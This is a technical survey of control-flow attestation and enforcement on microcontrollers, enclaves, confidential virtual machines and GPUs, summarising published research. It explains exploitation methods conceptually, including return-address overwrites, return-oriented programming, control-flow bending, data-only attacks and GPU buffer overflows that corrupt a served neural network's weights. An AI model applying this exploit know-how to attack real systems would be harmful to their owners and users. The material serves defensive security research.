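The criticism is right about native programs, but a runtime can prevent many of the attacks that C-FLAT detects. The table shows what the four attacks do to three versions of the login program, assuming the runtime has no exploitable bugs and the program calls no native libraries.

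| Attack | Native C | C compiled to WebAssembly | Java |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run injected code | works unless memory is write-xor-execute | blocked | blocked |
| Overwrite a return address | works | blocked | blocked |
| Overwrite `auth` | works | can work | blocked |
| Redirect `reply` to a private key | works | can work | blocked |

Java checks the bounds of every array, so the 201st byte of an overlong request causes an error instead of overwriting the memory next to the buffer. Java programs also can't turn a number into a memory address. WebAssembly keeps code and return addresses outside the memory that a module can write to, but it checks only that each access falls somewhere within that memory. If the compiler places the buffer, `auth` and `reply` there, an overflow can still corrupt the two variables. WebAssembly thus stops the attacks that a control-flow graph would reveal, but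 not data-only attacks, which are harder to detect through attestation.

The real SSH attack from 2005 would probably have failed against a server written in Java, because Java would have stopped its out-of-bounds write with an error. The attacker might have crashed the server but wouldn't have got a root shell.

A Java virtual machine is itself a large native program, though, and a memory bug in it exposes it to the same attacks it prevents in the programs it runs. It also usually compiles bytecode into machine code as the program runs, so a load-time hash can't cover the instructions the processor executes. A full Java virtual machine doesn't fit on the smallest microcontrollers, so much of the embedded C code that C-FLAT's successors attest would have to stay native.

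## If a processor can block illegal jumps, why attest the path as well?

Programs that have to stay in native C can get some protection from the processor. Intel and Arm have built forms of control-flow integrity into their chips, so a hijacked return may crash the program before it does any harm.

### What Intel and Arm processors check

Intel's version, Control-flow Enforcement Technology, has two parts. One is a shadow stack like the one a verifier keeps when it reads a log, except that the processor maintains it. Each call saves the return address on both the ordinary stack and the shadow stack, which is in protected memory that normal write instructions can't change. Each return compares the two copies, and a mismatch raises an exception that normally ends the program.

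Intel's indirect branch tracking covers calls and jumps whose destination the program reads from memory. The compiler marks each legitimate destination with a special instruction called a landing pad, and the processor raises an exception if such a call or jump arrives anywhere else. Arm's branch target identification (BTI) works similarly but has separate landing pads for calls and jumps.

Arm also has pointer authentication, which protects the address itself. The processor fills the unused upper bits of a 64-bit address with a short code computed from the address and a secret key, then checks the code before the program uses the address. Compilers mostly use this to sign return addresses.

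| Mechanism | What it checks | Cost | Known gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel shadow stack | A return goes back to its own call | A second write per call, a second read per return | Attacks through exception handling |
| Intel indirect branch tracking | An indirect jump or call arrives at a landing pad | One short instruction per destination | Accepts any landing pad |
| Arm BTI | The same, with separate pads for calls and jumps | One short instruction per destination | Accepts any pad of the right kind |
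| Arm pointer authentication | The code in an address is valid | About 3% of running time for returns, up to 17% in extreme cases | Attackers may guess the code |

The percentages come from earlier measurements cited in *On Bridging the Gap between Control Flow Integrity and Attestation Schemes* (Ammar, Abdelraoof and Vlasceanu, 2024). Ammar was also the first author of the review of runtime defences that previous sections draw on.

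Landing pads add little overhead because they don't tie each jump to its own destinations. In the earlier example of a device with twenty command handlers, a maintenance menu calls the factory-reset function through a stored address, so that function needs a landing pad. An attacker who overwrites an entry in the command table can then call the function without the processor raising an exception.

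The other gaps take more skill to exploit. Ammar and colleagues' review describes CHOP, an attack on the routine that searches the stack for a handler when a program throws an exception. An attacker who corrupts the data this routine reads can redirect the program without an ordinary return, so the shadow stack has nothing to compare. PACMAN got past pointer authentication on Apple's M1 chip by using speculative execution, in which a processor runs instructions before it knows whether they are needed.

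### The case for enforcement alone

Enforcement can stop an attack before it does damage. In the syringe pump experiment, C-FLAT detected the return-oriented attack from a report sent after the run, when the pump had already dispensed the liquid. A shadow stack would have stopped the program at the first return to a forged address.

The processor's built-in checks also need much less supporting infrastructure. The device doesn't have to store a log, hold a signing key or reach a network, and nobody has to run a verifier. The checks also avoid the extra processor time needed by systems that enforce a policy by decoding Intel PT traces. An owner who only wants to stop hijacked jumps on their own machine gains little from attestation.

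Stopping the program is not always safe, however. A drone may crash if its flight controller exits in mid-air, even though the hijacking was blocked. ECFI, a scheme for industrial controllers, therefore logs violations by default and makes killing the program optional. False positives can also cause an enforcement scheme to stop a program that is running correctly, and Ammar and colleagues report that two of the more precise software schemes, OS-CFI and CFI-LB, have produced them.

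### The case for evidence

A processor that blocks illegal jumps checks each jump individually, while a log records the path the program took. Suppose a programmer adds a maintenance command that opens a valve and forgets to require a login. The command corrupts no memory and makes only legal jumps, so the processor raises no exception. A log would show that the program reached the valve routine without passing the login check.

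A log can also give a remote party evidence of how the program ran. If a customer's device kills a hijacked program, the bank at the other end of the connection doesn't learn about it. If the attack gets past the device's defences, the owner may not learn about it either. Control-flow attestation can also record paths that control-flow integrity checks accept, so Ammar and colleagues reject the common view that it merely moves those checks to a stronger computer.

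### Bending a program without breaking the graph

Control-flow bending is a good test of both arguments. *Control-Flow Bending* (Carlini, Barresi and colleagues, 2015) examined the strictest policy that a fixed graph can support without breaking the program, and found that an attacker could still do serious harm while staying inside the graph.

Some of these attacks exploit a function that can overwrite its own return address. Suppose the login program uses one copying function in two places:

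```
1000  read:    call copy       copy the request
1004           go to check

3000  admin:   call copy       copy the session record
3004           open an administrator's session
```

The graph has edges from `copy` to both 1004 and 3004, so it allows mismatched returns like those C-FLAT's verifier had to exclude. An attacker sends a request that makes `copy` replace its return address, 1004, with 3004. The program then jumps to 3004, which the graph allows, and opens an administrator's session.

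A shadow stack blocks this attack because the return address it stored is 1004. Carlini and colleagues concluded that control-flow integrity needs a shadow stack. In three of their six cases, adding one stopped the attacker from running arbitrary code. A verifier with a full log would detect the same mismatch, but only after the session had opened, so enforcement works better here.

The comparison changes when the attacker does not modify the return addresses. The table covers several attacks on the version of the login program that sends its reply through a stored address.

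| Attack | Landing pads | Shadow stack | Log, checked against the graph and a shadow stack | Log, also compared with a list of logins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point the stored address into the middle of `admin` | blocked | missed | detected | detected |
| Point it at the start of `admin`, which has a landing pad | missed | missed | detected if the graph is precise | detected |
| Make `copy` return into `admin` | missed | blocked | detected | detected |
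| Set `auth` to true | missed | missed | missed | detected |
| Point `reply` at a private key | missed | missed | missed | missed |

The last two columns use the same log and differ only in what else the verifier knows, so a full log makes detection possible but doesn't guarantee it. Ammar and colleagues write that bending should be visible in most schemes' evidence, but that nobody had yet concretely evaluated how well a verifier detects it.

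### Attesting only that enforcement was on

A device could instead enforce a policy and prove to a verifier that it did so. The report might contain the hash of a program compiled with landing pads, the hash of an operating system that turns on the processor's checks, and one bit for whether any check failed. Such a report takes up a few dozen bytes, while a log might take up megabytes, and the verifier doesn't need to reconstruct a path. The report also reveals nothing about what the user was doing.

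The verifier learns that the device would have blocked certain attacks, provided no attacker could switch the checks off after the measurement. It learns nothing about attacks that the policy accepts. In the table above, a device with both landing pads and a shadow stack would send a clean report even after the attacker set `auth` to true. Ammar and colleagues make this objection to schemes that attest adherence to a local policy, such as the 2019 design RIM.

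As with OAT's on-device checks, the operator has no log to search if someone later finds a gap in the policy. The one-bit report may still be the better choice for a large program if collecting a log would be impractical.

### Two registers instead of a log: CFA+

CFA+, which Ammar and colleagues propose in a 2024 paper, enforces a policy and also gives the verifier a small piece of evidence about the path. It is for ordinary C programs on 64-bit Arm processors with BTI. It trusts the operating system kernel and uses a TPM to sign reports.

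The compiler gives each call it protects a 64-bit identifier and reserves two processor registers. The first, the state register, holds the XOR of the identifiers of all calls that have not yet returned. XOR is an operation on bits, and applying it twice with the same number restores the original value. The program therefore XORs a call's identifier into the register before the call and removes it by XORing it in again after the call returns.

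The program also XORs each return address with the state register before saving it on the stack, and reverses this before returning. Here is an example with short identifiers, in hexadecimal:

```
main calls func1 (identifier 5a)       state = 00 XOR 5a = 5a
func1 calls func2 (identifier 3c)      state = 5a XOR 3c = 66
func2 saves its return address, 1008   stored as 1008 XOR 66 = 106e
func2 restores the address             106e XOR 66 = 1008
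func2 returns and func1 removes 3c     state = 66 XOR 3c = 5a
```

An attacker who overwrites the stored value with 3004 sends the program to 3004 XOR 66 = 3062, which probably has no landing pad. But the identifiers are not secret, so an attacker who has studied the binary can write 3062 instead. The program then returns to 3004, which has a landing pad because it follows a call. The code there removes the identifier of its own call, say 91, which changes the state to 66 XOR 91 = f7. The next return address that the program restores with this state will be wrong. The attacker can run only the instructions before that point, but these may be enough to open a session.

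The second register, called the reference register, helps with calls that the first can't fully protect. Before calling a shared library, the program copies the state into the reference register, and after the call it checks that the two still match. When the program calls a function through a stored address, the function uses the reference register to check that it should accept the caller's identifier.

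If a check fails, the kernel logs both registers and the address of the current instruction, and can end the program. A verifier can also request these three values at any time. The verifier then uses a SAT solver, which searches for yes-or-no choices that satisfy a set of conditions, to find a chain of calls from `main` whose identifiers combine to the reported state. If no chain fits, or if the current instruction isn't in any function on the chain, the verifier treats the program as compromised.

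This evidence covers the calls that are open when the report is made. When a call returns normally, its identifier cancels out, so the state register holds no record of a valve that the program opened and closed a minute ago. CFA+ can reveal some bending attacks, because a return to the wrong caller leaves the wrong state. Data-only attacks such as the corrupted `auth` flag are outside its threat model, and the verifier can't search CFA+'s reports for them afterwards.

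The published costs are low for a scheme of this kind:

| Measurement | Result |
|---|---|
| Average slowdown, all benchmarks | 1.5% |
| Slowdown of the nginx web server | 2.7% |
| Largest slowdown | 4.6% |
| Average increase in code size | 22% |
| Largest increase in code size | 48% |
| Time to verify a report, on a laptop | usually under a second, up to 80 seconds for a compiler |

Ammar and colleagues cite an average slowdown of 42.3% for ReCFA, which keeps the full path. They also reproduced a 2013 nginx vulnerability, used it to start another program, and found that CFA+ stopped the attack. They measured CFA+ on an emulator because the only commercial machines with BTI that they knew of were Apple's M2 and M3 laptops, which Linux didn't yet fully support. They expect CFA+ to perform better on real processors, but this still needs testing.

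The emulator matters for security as well as speed, because CFA+ assumes that BTI checks returns. Arm's architecture exempts the ordinary return instruction, and Ammar and colleagues' review lists BTI as covering indirect calls and jumps but not returns. An attacker who computes the right mask could therefore return to any instruction, even one without a landing pad, and only a later check might detect this. For Arm's microcontrollers, the CFA+ paper does recognise the exemption, and it proposes that the compiler replace each return with an ordinary jump to the same address, which BTI checks. The paper reports that the number of return-oriented gadgets fell from as many as 1,791 in one program to zero, but that result would hold only with this change.

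The paper's largest program has about 2^59 paths, and the state register can hold 2^64 values. An arbitrary wrong state therefore has a 3% chance of matching the state of some legitimate path, which appears to be what the paper's collision estimate means. But with this many paths, at least two legitimate ones are practically certain to share a state, so the verifier can't rely on the state alone and also needs the current instruction's address.

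### Making sure the report arrives: ACFA

When malware discards a report, the missing report is suspicious but doesn't show how the attacker got in. Runtime auditing adds a guarantee that the evidence arrives even from a compromised device.

Caulfield, Rattanavipanon and De Oliveira Nunes (2023), in *ACFA*, provided this for the MSP430, building on VRASED. Extra hardware records each jump in a log that no software can write to. It also takes control away from the application whenever any of the following happens:

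- a timer expires;
- the log is full;
- the attested operation ends;
- the device starts or resets.

It does this with a non-maskable interrupt, which software can't switch off. The interrupt starts a trusted routine that computes an HMAC over the program and the log, then sends the report to the verifier. The application stays paused until the verifier replies, and the routine resends the report in the meantime in case the network lost it.

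The verifier's reply contains a counter higher than in any earlier reply, a decision, and a code that only a holder of the shared key can compute. An attacker on the network therefore can't forge an approval or replay an old one. If the verifier approves, the application resumes where it stopped. If not, the trusted routine repairs the device, for example by erasing its memory, installing new software or shutting it down. After a repair, the device attests itself again to show the verifier that the repair took place.

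Crashing the device during the wait doesn't help malware escape, because the trusted routine is the first code to run after a reset.

The guarantee depends on the report eventually getting through. If an attacker blocks the network, ACFA's strict policy keeps the application paused for as long as the blockade lasts, which stops the device's normal work along with the malware. Anyone able to jam a sensor's radio could therefore stop the sensor without finding a bug in its software. Caulfield and colleagues also describe a looser policy, in which the device stops waiting after a set time and either repairs itself or resumes. Resuming keeps the device available but loses the guarantee.

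### The same guarantee on existing chips: TRACES

TRACES gives the same guarantee on Arm microcontrollers with TrustZone-M, without new hardware. The application runs in the Normal World under the control of a supervisor in the Secure World. Since the chip has no circuit for this log, a tool adds instructions that call the Secure World at each branch in the program.

Before a run, the supervisor hashes the program and makes it unwritable, as RAP-Track does. It also makes the data memory non-executable, locks these settings, and starts a timer that belongs to the Secure World. When the timer expires, the log fills up or the run ends, the supervisor sends:

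```
report = log size, log, MAC(key; program hash, log size, log, challenge)
```

MAC stands for message authentication code. In its reply, the verifier tells the supervisor to continue the run, end it or repair the device. If the device resets during a run, the supervisor finds the unfinished log at the next start and sends it before any other software runs, so a crash caused by an exploit can still be investigated.

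Caulfield and colleagues measured eight small programs, five of them for sensors and similar devices. The table shows some of these programs, with the time each took for one task before and after the researchers added the recording instructions.

| Program | Original | With recording | Log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ultrasonic sensor | 0.2 ms | 0.4 ms | 56 bytes |
| Syringe pump | 0.8 ms | 1.8 ms | 1,400 bytes |
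| GPS receiver | 0.4 ms | 3.0 ms | 2,596 bytes |
| Checksum | 1.2 ms | 9.4 ms | 8,204 bytes |
| Binary search | 0.6 ms | 13.4 ms | 12,900 bytes |

The slowdown ranges from about 2 to 22 times, depending mostly on whether the tool can summarise the loops. The ultrasonic sensor's program made 1,015 jumps, but its log holds only 56 bytes because a simple loop needs a single entry. The binary search made 3,225 jumps and logged all of them, at four bytes each.

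These times don't include the wait for the verifier, which may matter more. At 38,400 bits per second, the rate at which the test device in the RESPEC-CFA experiments sends data, the log of the binary search takes 3.4 seconds to send, while the task itself originally took 0.6 milliseconds. Even on a fast network, the device does nothing else after each report until the reply arrives.

A pause at the wrong moment can be dangerous. The injection program from an earlier section switches the pump on, waits, and switches it off. If the log filled up during the wait, the supervisor would take over with the pump still running, and the patient would keep receiving medicine until the verifier replied. A designer could avoid this by having the trusted code put the outputs in a safe state before waiting for the verifier, or by keeping such operations short enough to fit in one log. The papers' usual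 example, a device that reads a sensor on request and returns a value, tolerates pauses much better.

Caulfield and colleagues suggest a relaxed policy for time-critical devices, in which the application keeps running after a report and the supervisor requires a reply only when the timer next expires. If no reply to the first report has arrived by then, the next report includes the old log too. With a one-second timer, a hijacked program can do harm for up to two seconds instead of one. A shadow stack would stop the same program at its first false return, so the two defences work well together on a chip that has both.

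Repair also depends on the verifier judging the path correctly. If it mistakes a rare but legitimate path for an attack, it may erase a healthy device. Erasing the data memory removes the attacker's changes but leaves the bug in the program, so the same request would work again after the restart. To prevent that, the verifier has to use the log to find the bug and then send a corrected program.

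## Can server programs inside enclaves and confidential virtual machines be attested this way?

An enclave or a confidential virtual machine protects the software on a rented server from the cloud provider, but not from requests that exploit bugs in it. So the customer has as much reason to want evidence of the program's path as the owner of a syringe pump does. But several assumptions behind the schemes for microcontrollers do not hold on a server.

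### What changes on a server

A server handles many requests at once in separate threads. If a root of trust put the jumps of two threads into one hash chain, the result would depend on how the processor interleaved them. Two threads that each make ten jumps can interleave in 184,756 ways, all of them legitimate. Keeping one record per thread avoids this but loses the order of events between threads. If one thread checks that a user is logged in and another logs the user out before the request runs, each thread's record still looks normal on its own.

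Most server programs also call shared libraries, such as OpenSSL for encryption. The operating system usually loads these at random addresses, so a scheme can't identify blocks by address as C-FLAT does. A library update also changes the graph of every program that uses the library. Java virtual machines and similar runtimes write new machine code as they run, so nobody can compute that code's graph in advance.

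ScaRR and ReCFA trust the operating system. An enclave can't, because an attacker may control the operating system and use it to delay, drop or replay any evidence that passes through it. A confidential virtual machine protects the guest's kernel, but a remote attacker may still take it over. *Veil* (Ahmad, Ou and colleagues, 2023) reports that Linux has more than 31 million lines of code and that hundreds of vulnerabilities are discovered in it each year.

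A server may run for months, so a scheme can't wait for the program to finish before signing a report. It has to divide the run into segments and report on each one. Longer segments give an attacker more time to act before anyone checks.

### An enclave that records its own path

GuaranTEE divides a program's run at request boundaries, and its verifier finds the first wrong edge in a recorded path. Its example is a service that signs the European Union's digital COVID-19 certificates. One SGX enclave runs the service and records its path, and another checks the record against a control-flow graph. The results go to the service's owner rather than its clients, because the clients may be the attackers.

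The compiler identifies the entry and exit of each block by an ID instead of an address, so address randomization doesn't interfere. For returns and other indirect jumps, the program XORs the ID with the distance to the destination. A hijacked jump therefore produces a wrong ID even if it lands in a library that has no recording code. The service's enclave collects 10,000 IDs at a time, encrypts them, and places them in memory it shares with the checking enclave. The host can also reach this memory, but the batches are numbered, so the checking enclave detects if one is missing.

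With these settings, a signing request took 57.3 microseconds instead of 54.8, about 5% longer. Checking it took another 28.5 microseconds on a second thread, not counting the time that thread spent waiting for new batches. The overhead was much larger on ten compute-heavy benchmarks, ranging from 4 to 713 times the original running time and averaging 225 times.

The gap probably comes from how often each program records an ID. The signing service recorded one about every 101 nanoseconds, and handing an ID to the other enclave takes about 38 nanoseconds, so the service rarely had to wait. A tight loop produces IDs much faster. The service produced only about 539 IDs per request, which is very few for a program that sets up an encrypted connection and signs a hash. OpenSSL's internal jumps therefore probably went unrecorded, and 5% would be too low for a service that also had to attest its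 libraries.

The checking enclave builds its graph from trial requests, which carries the same risk of false alarms as C-FLAT's test runs. It also checks each edge separately and keeps no shadow stack, so it misses mismatched returns.

The recording code runs in the same enclave as the vulnerable service. An attacker who overwrites a return address can't stop the program from recording that return, because the recording comes just before the jump. Deleting the ID afterwards is also difficult, because each ID extends a hash chain that starts from a secret, which the enclave erases after use. The checking enclave has the same secret, so it can recompute the chain and compare the results.

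This protection depends on the attacker knowing only the latest hash, but *GuaranTEE* assumes a malicious client can at some point control all of the service's data memory. Such a client might copy the hash before hijacking the service, restore it afterwards, and append the IDs of an honest request. The client could also make the enclave stop sending batches, which the owner might mistake for a lack of requests. The paper's security analysis doesn't address either possibility. The design also doesn't hold back the service's output until the check finishes, so a stolen signing key could leave the enclave before anyone saw the alarm.

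### Counting from outside the enclave

Pott and colleagues moved the recording out of the watched enclave. Their scheme, HPCCFA, uses performance counters, which are processor registers that count events such as executed instructions. They built it on Keystone, an open-source enclave system for RISC-V processors in which a small trusted program called the security monitor controls every switch into and out of an enclave. The monitor starts the counters just before the enclave runs and stops them when the enclave exits, and no other software can reconfigure them.

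An enclave can't use the network or the disk directly. It has to leave its results in memory that it shares with the host and then exit. HPCCFA checks the path at this point:

1. The monitor takes control, stores the counters and the address of the exit, and keeps the shared memory locked.
2. A second enclave, called the tracer, receives these values and looks for a path in the control-flow graph that explains them.
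3. If the tracer finds one, the monitor unlocks the shared memory and the host can read the result. If not, the monitor stops the watched enclave and the memory stays locked.

An attacker who hijacks an enclave can therefore act inside it for a while, but can't send anything out through its normal channel. Pott and colleagues treat leaks through side channels, such as the timing of memory accesses, as out of scope. The watched enclave's attestation report covers the hash of its tracer, and the monitor won't run the enclave unless that tracer is attached, so a remote customer can confirm that the checks were on.

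Before deployment, a tool extracts the control-flow graph from the binary and calculates how much each block adds to each counter. To make these predictions exact, Pott and colleagues ran short sequences of every instruction the processor supports and noted which counters changed. They use only events that occur the same number of times whenever the same code runs, such as instructions and branches but not cache misses.

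For the login program from the first section, the counts for an administrator's run might look like this:

```
                                 instructions   branches
prepare and call read                  4            1
copy one byte, repeat if needed        3            1
return from read                       1            1
check auth                             2            1
open a session and exit               12            0
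```

A request of one byte gives 22 instructions and 4 branches, and every further byte adds 3 and 1. With 200 bytes, the monitor reports (619, 203), and the tracer finds that

(619, 203) = (22, 4) + 199 × (3, 1)

In general, the tracer takes each path p that passes through no block twice, together with the loops v₁ to vₙ that touch it, and looks for whole numbers x₁ to xₙ, none of them negative, such that

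measured counts = p + x₁v₁ + … + xₙvₙ

It uses a standard optimisation method, integer linear programming, to find out whether such numbers exist.

Suppose an attacker sends 300 bytes and overwrites the return address so that the program skips the check. The counters show 917 instructions and 302 branches. An honest run with 302 branches would make 298 extra passes of the loop and execute 916 instructions, so the tracer rejects the run.

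The attack would succeed if the check took 3 instructions instead of 2. An honest run with 299 bytes would then also give (917, 302), because skipping the check and copying one more byte cancel out. Counting memory reads as well wouldn't help, since checking `auth` and copying a byte each read one value.

### Why no honest run fails

The tracer accepts 299 passes through a loop that fills a 200-byte buffer because the graph contains no limit on loops. Even if the source code fixes a loop at 16 passes, the graph usually shows only a jump back to the start. If the compiler unrolls the loop into 16 copies of its body, the graph does include the number. Pott and colleagues also accept an inner loop without its outer loop, which simplifies the search and lets even more runs through.

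These choices let some attacks through, but they never cause a false alarm. Every honest run consists of a path and some whole number of passes through its loops, and the predicted counts are exact, so the equation always has a solution. Avoiding false alarms matters more here than in a scheme that only reports, because a false alarm would stop the service.

The guarantee holds only if the graph is complete. Ghidra, the analysis tool that Pott and colleagues used, doesn't find all the destinations of indirect jumps. For a test program that calls functions through pointers, they added the missing destinations with a compiler extension, which requires the source code. Their method also can't follow recursive functions. Keystone's runtime contains some, so they placed an exit before and after each one and left the code between them unchecked.

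### Detection against length

Pott and colleagues tested HPCCFA on a four-core RISC-V board with two programs, one that prints a greeting and one that signs and verifies a message with a small cryptographic library. They simulated attacks by removing, replacing or inserting single blocks in a recorded run. Such small changes should be harder to detect than most real attacks.

The stretches between exits ranged from fewer than 100 instructions to more than 100 million. At first there were so few exits that the list of possible paths took up several gigabytes, so the researchers added 16 exits to the runtime and 8 to the signing program. The table gives the results for the signing program. One column counts every stretch equally, and the next weights each by its number of instructions.

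| Set-up | Stretches | Detected, equal weight | Detected, by instructions | Running time | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attestation | – | – | – | 0.81 s | – |
| 3 counters | 30 | 74–75% | 0% | 1.88 s | 1 min 29 s |
| 17 counters | 30 | 89–91% | 0–13% | not measured | 1 min 40 s |
| 17 counters, 49 more exits | 102,619 | 100% | 100% | 11.7 s | 23 min 13 s |

With three counters, HPCCFA detected most changes in the short stretches but none in the few long ones, where the program does nearly all its work. A long stretch has many loops, and combinations of their counts can produce almost any total. Adding counters helped only a little because most of the new ones counted instructions the program rarely used. Adding exits solved this by leaving few loops in each stretch. In the greeting program, which has no very long stretches, HPCCFA already detected 92–93% of block changes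 with three counters.

Nobody has shown the last row of the table working on a real machine. The board can count only three things at once, so the researchers calculated the 17-counter results from recorded runs. The tracer enclave only wrote the counts to a file, and a Python program on a separate Intel server checked them, so the running times leave out the wait for a verdict. Only 788 of the 102,619 stretches are distinct, so reusing earlier verdicts would cut the checking time to 1 minute 9 seconds, which is still about 85 times as long as the program takes without attestation.

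The simulated attacks were also random, but an attacker who knows which events the monitor counts could add harmless instructions until the totals matched those of a legitimate path. Pott and colleagues suggest choosing the counted events at random for each stretch, so that the attacker would have to match every event that might be counted.

An attacker can't escape the checks by jumping over the extra exits, because the resulting sequence of exits wouldn't match any path the tracer accepts as legitimate. In GuaranTEE, by contrast, a fully compromised enclave still produces its own evidence.

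### A monitor beneath the guest's kernel

Ordinary attestation of a confidential virtual machine already covers some software that loads after it starts. On AMD's SEV-SNP, the measured kernel can check the hash of the root file system, and the Linux feature dm-verity then verifies each disk block, according to the primer *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026). Intel's TDX has four registers for components loaded after launch, according to *Proof of Cloud* (2025). These measurements show only what was loaded, and they depend largely on the guest's kernel.

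SEV-SNP also lets a guest protect a monitor from the guest's kernel. Software in the guest runs at one of four virtual machine privilege levels, and code at level 0, the most privileged, decides which memory the other levels may read, write or execute. A kernel at a less privileged level can't remove these restrictions. Several research systems therefore run a small monitor at level 0 and Linux at a less privileged level.

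Ahmad and colleagues built such a monitor with about 4,100 lines of code. It prevents the kernel from executing memory that it can also write, and it checks the signature of each kernel module before installing it. It also keeps the system's audit log in memory that the kernel can only add to, and stores each entry before the event happens. An attacker who takes over the kernel can therefore add false entries but can't erase the ones that show how the attack began. Programs that used one of the monitor's services slowed by 2% to 64%, although the paper's introduction gives a maximum of 18%.

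*00SEVen* (Schwarz and Rossow, 2024) runs an agent at level 0 that lets the machine's owner inspect the guest's memory and registers over an encrypted connection. The agent can pause the guest to avoid reading memory halfway through an update. It can also set traps that report when the guest calls a particular kernel function, which would show a few points along the kernel's path but not the jumps between them. Schwarz and Rossow assume that the attacker in the guest and the cloud operator don't cooperate, because otherwise the operator could give the malware time to remove its traces before an inspection.

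Neither system checks which ordinary programs and libraries run. *PS-UIE* (Mao and Chang, 2026) uses a level-0 monitor to hash every program and shared library before its code can run, and to compare the hash with a signed list. The monitor records each decision in a log and extends a virtual TPM register with the log entry, so a remote verifier can detect later changes to the log. The verifier thus gets an up-to-date record of a server's libraries, including those it loads weeks after starting.

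Starting a program took 1.1 times as long with 4 kB of code and about nine times as long with 1 MB, but a server incurs this delay only when it loads code. Generated code is a harder problem because the monitor blocks programs from making memory executable when no file backs it. An ordinary Java virtual machine would therefore probably not work without an exception to the policy.

The monitor is also notified of new code only by hooks in the guest's kernel. Mao and Chang assume that these hooks work correctly. A compromised kernel could skip the request and load the code anyway, unless something else protects the hooks. Ahmad and colleagues' monitor might protect them, since it keeps the kernel's code from changing.

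### The path inside a confidential virtual machine

All three monitors check code, memory or events. As of October 2026, no published scheme appears to attest the path a program takes inside a confidential virtual machine. The closest is EVOLVE, the system for serving machine-learning models in a TDX guest. It checks writes and calls through stored addresses but reports only whether any check failed.

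Pott and colleagues expect that HPCCFA could move to TDX or Arm CCA, because both have a trusted layer that handles switches between protected and unprotected software, as Keystone's monitor does. They confirmed that some counters on Intel processors give repeatable results. But only Intel can change TDX's trusted layer, and no hardware with CCA was available when they wrote.

A level-0 monitor on SEV-SNP would be easier for a customer to install, but it would need a way to record jumps, and entering it at every branch would be very slow. Schwarz and Rossow explain that a virtual processor can't change its own privilege level, so each switch has to go through the hypervisor. A program could collect its jumps in batches, as in GuaranTEE, but then it would again be producing its own evidence.

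The guest's operating system makes counting harder too. HPCCFA can calculate the possible paths in advance because an enclave exits at fixed instructions. A virtual machine switches between processes whenever a timer interrupts it, so a run can stop at any instruction. The monitor would have to keep separate counts for each thread, and the tracer would have to search for paths between points nobody could list beforehand.

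## Can the path taken by code on a GPU be attested?

In a machine-learning server, the CPU offloads most of the arithmetic to a graphics processor (GPU). The schemes described so far track only the code that runs on the CPU, so their evidence does not cover the GPU's work.

### How a GPU runs a program

CUDA, NVIDIA's programming system for GPUs, extends C++. The part of a CUDA program that runs on the CPU allocates GPU memory, copies data into it and launches functions that run on the GPU. These functions are called kernels but are unrelated to operating-system kernels. The CUDA runtime copies a kernel's machine code to the GPU and starts it but, according to Lindenmeier and colleagues, does not check that this is the kernel the programmer intended.

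Each launch also sets how many blocks of threads will run the kernel and how many threads each block has. A launch with 8 blocks of 32 threads runs 256 copies of the kernel, and each copy uses its block and thread numbers to work out which data to process. Changing the block or thread count can therefore change the result without changing any code.

The GPU executes threads in groups of 32 called warps. All the threads in a warp execute the same instruction at the same time, each on its own data. If a conditional branch sends some threads one way and the rest another, the warp diverges. The hardware then runs one set of threads while the other waits, then runs the other set, and normally rejoins them after the branch. A 32-bit active mask shows which threads are running, with one bit for each.

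### Overwriting a return address

Each GPU thread has its own stack. *Buffer overflow vulnerabilities in CUDA* (2015) found that an attacker could overwrite a function address stored there, but overwriting a return address seemed infeasible because the GPU kept it in an unknown place. NVIDIA introduced a new instruction set with its Volta GPUs in 2017, and Guo, Zhang and Yang (2024) showed in *GPU Memory Exploitation for Fun and Profit* that overwriting a return address is now feasible.

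On these newer GPUs, a function keeps its return address in a register. If it needs that register for something else, for example because it has many local variables or calls itself, it saves the address on the stack at a fixed distance from its local arrays. Guo and colleagues wrote past the end of such an array and made the function return to an address they chose.

Because GPU memory has no execute-permission bit, Guo and colleagues could also make a thread run data as code. The GPU's page tables have a read-only bit, but the driver leaves it unset even for code, so a thread can overwrite the program too. Guo and colleagues confirmed the weaknesses on four GPU generations, from Volta to Ada Lovelace.

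Return-oriented programming also works on GPUs. CUDA loads the same library code onto the GPU for every program, at a fixed address even when address randomisation is on. Guo and colleagues found 52 possible gadgets in this code.

They tried both kinds of attack on servers that classify images for remote users. Such a server keeps the weights of its neural network in GPU memory between requests, so one malicious request can make its answers to other users wrong. Their malicious request contained an image large enough to overflow an array. The table shows the accuracy of two networks after the attackers changed 10% of the weights in the first layer.

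| Network | Before the attack | After injected code | After return-oriented programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 87.4% | 10.0% | 87.1% |
| VGG-19 | 83.6% | 13.5% | 74.9% |

The return-oriented attack did less damage because the gadget let the attackers choose which weights to change but not the new values.

Guo and colleagues planted the bug themselves and found no comparable bug in the machine-learning frameworks. They also report that the optimised libraries cuBLAS and cuDNN almost never save a return address on the stack. Their results therefore show what an attacker could do with a suitable bug, but not how common such bugs are.

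Roels, Jacobs and Volckaert (2025), in *CUDA, Woulda, Shoulda*, found that the technique is more powerful than the first experiments suggested. They counted 278 usable gadgets in the CUDA runtime library and showed that an attacker can chain them to perform any computation. They also found weaknesses in the use of stack canaries, random values that the compiler places on the stack so that an overflow will change them. The compiler left canaries out of some vulnerable functions, and a failed check did not end the CPU program, so an attacker could keep guessing the value.

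### What GPU attestation covers now

Since its Hopper generation, NVIDIA has offered confidential computing on GPUs, which extends the protection of a confidential virtual machine to an attached GPU. NVIDIA publishes few details of how this works, so Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) reconstructed how it works on an H100 in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*.

The GPU has a secret burned into it during manufacture. When it starts, it derives a signing key from this secret and measurements of its firmware. Software in the virtual machine checks the GPU's certificates and then asks for a signed report. The report has 64 records, each with the hash of a component, such as a piece of firmware or a configuration. The verifier compares these hashes with the good values that NVIDIA publishes for each version of the driver and firmware, and the virtual machine can then put the GPU into service.

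As Gu and colleagues describe them, these records don't cover the customer's kernels, which arrive later over an encrypted channel that the cloud provider can't read. A customer who wants to know which kernels will run has to rely on the attestation of the virtual machine that sends them. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes the same division on newer GPUs, where Intel TDX produces the attestation report for the virtual machine and the GPU produces its own.

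Gu and colleagues found that the encryption also leaves the queue positions of the driver's management commands unprotected, so a hostile host might reorder, repeat or drop commands that it can't read.

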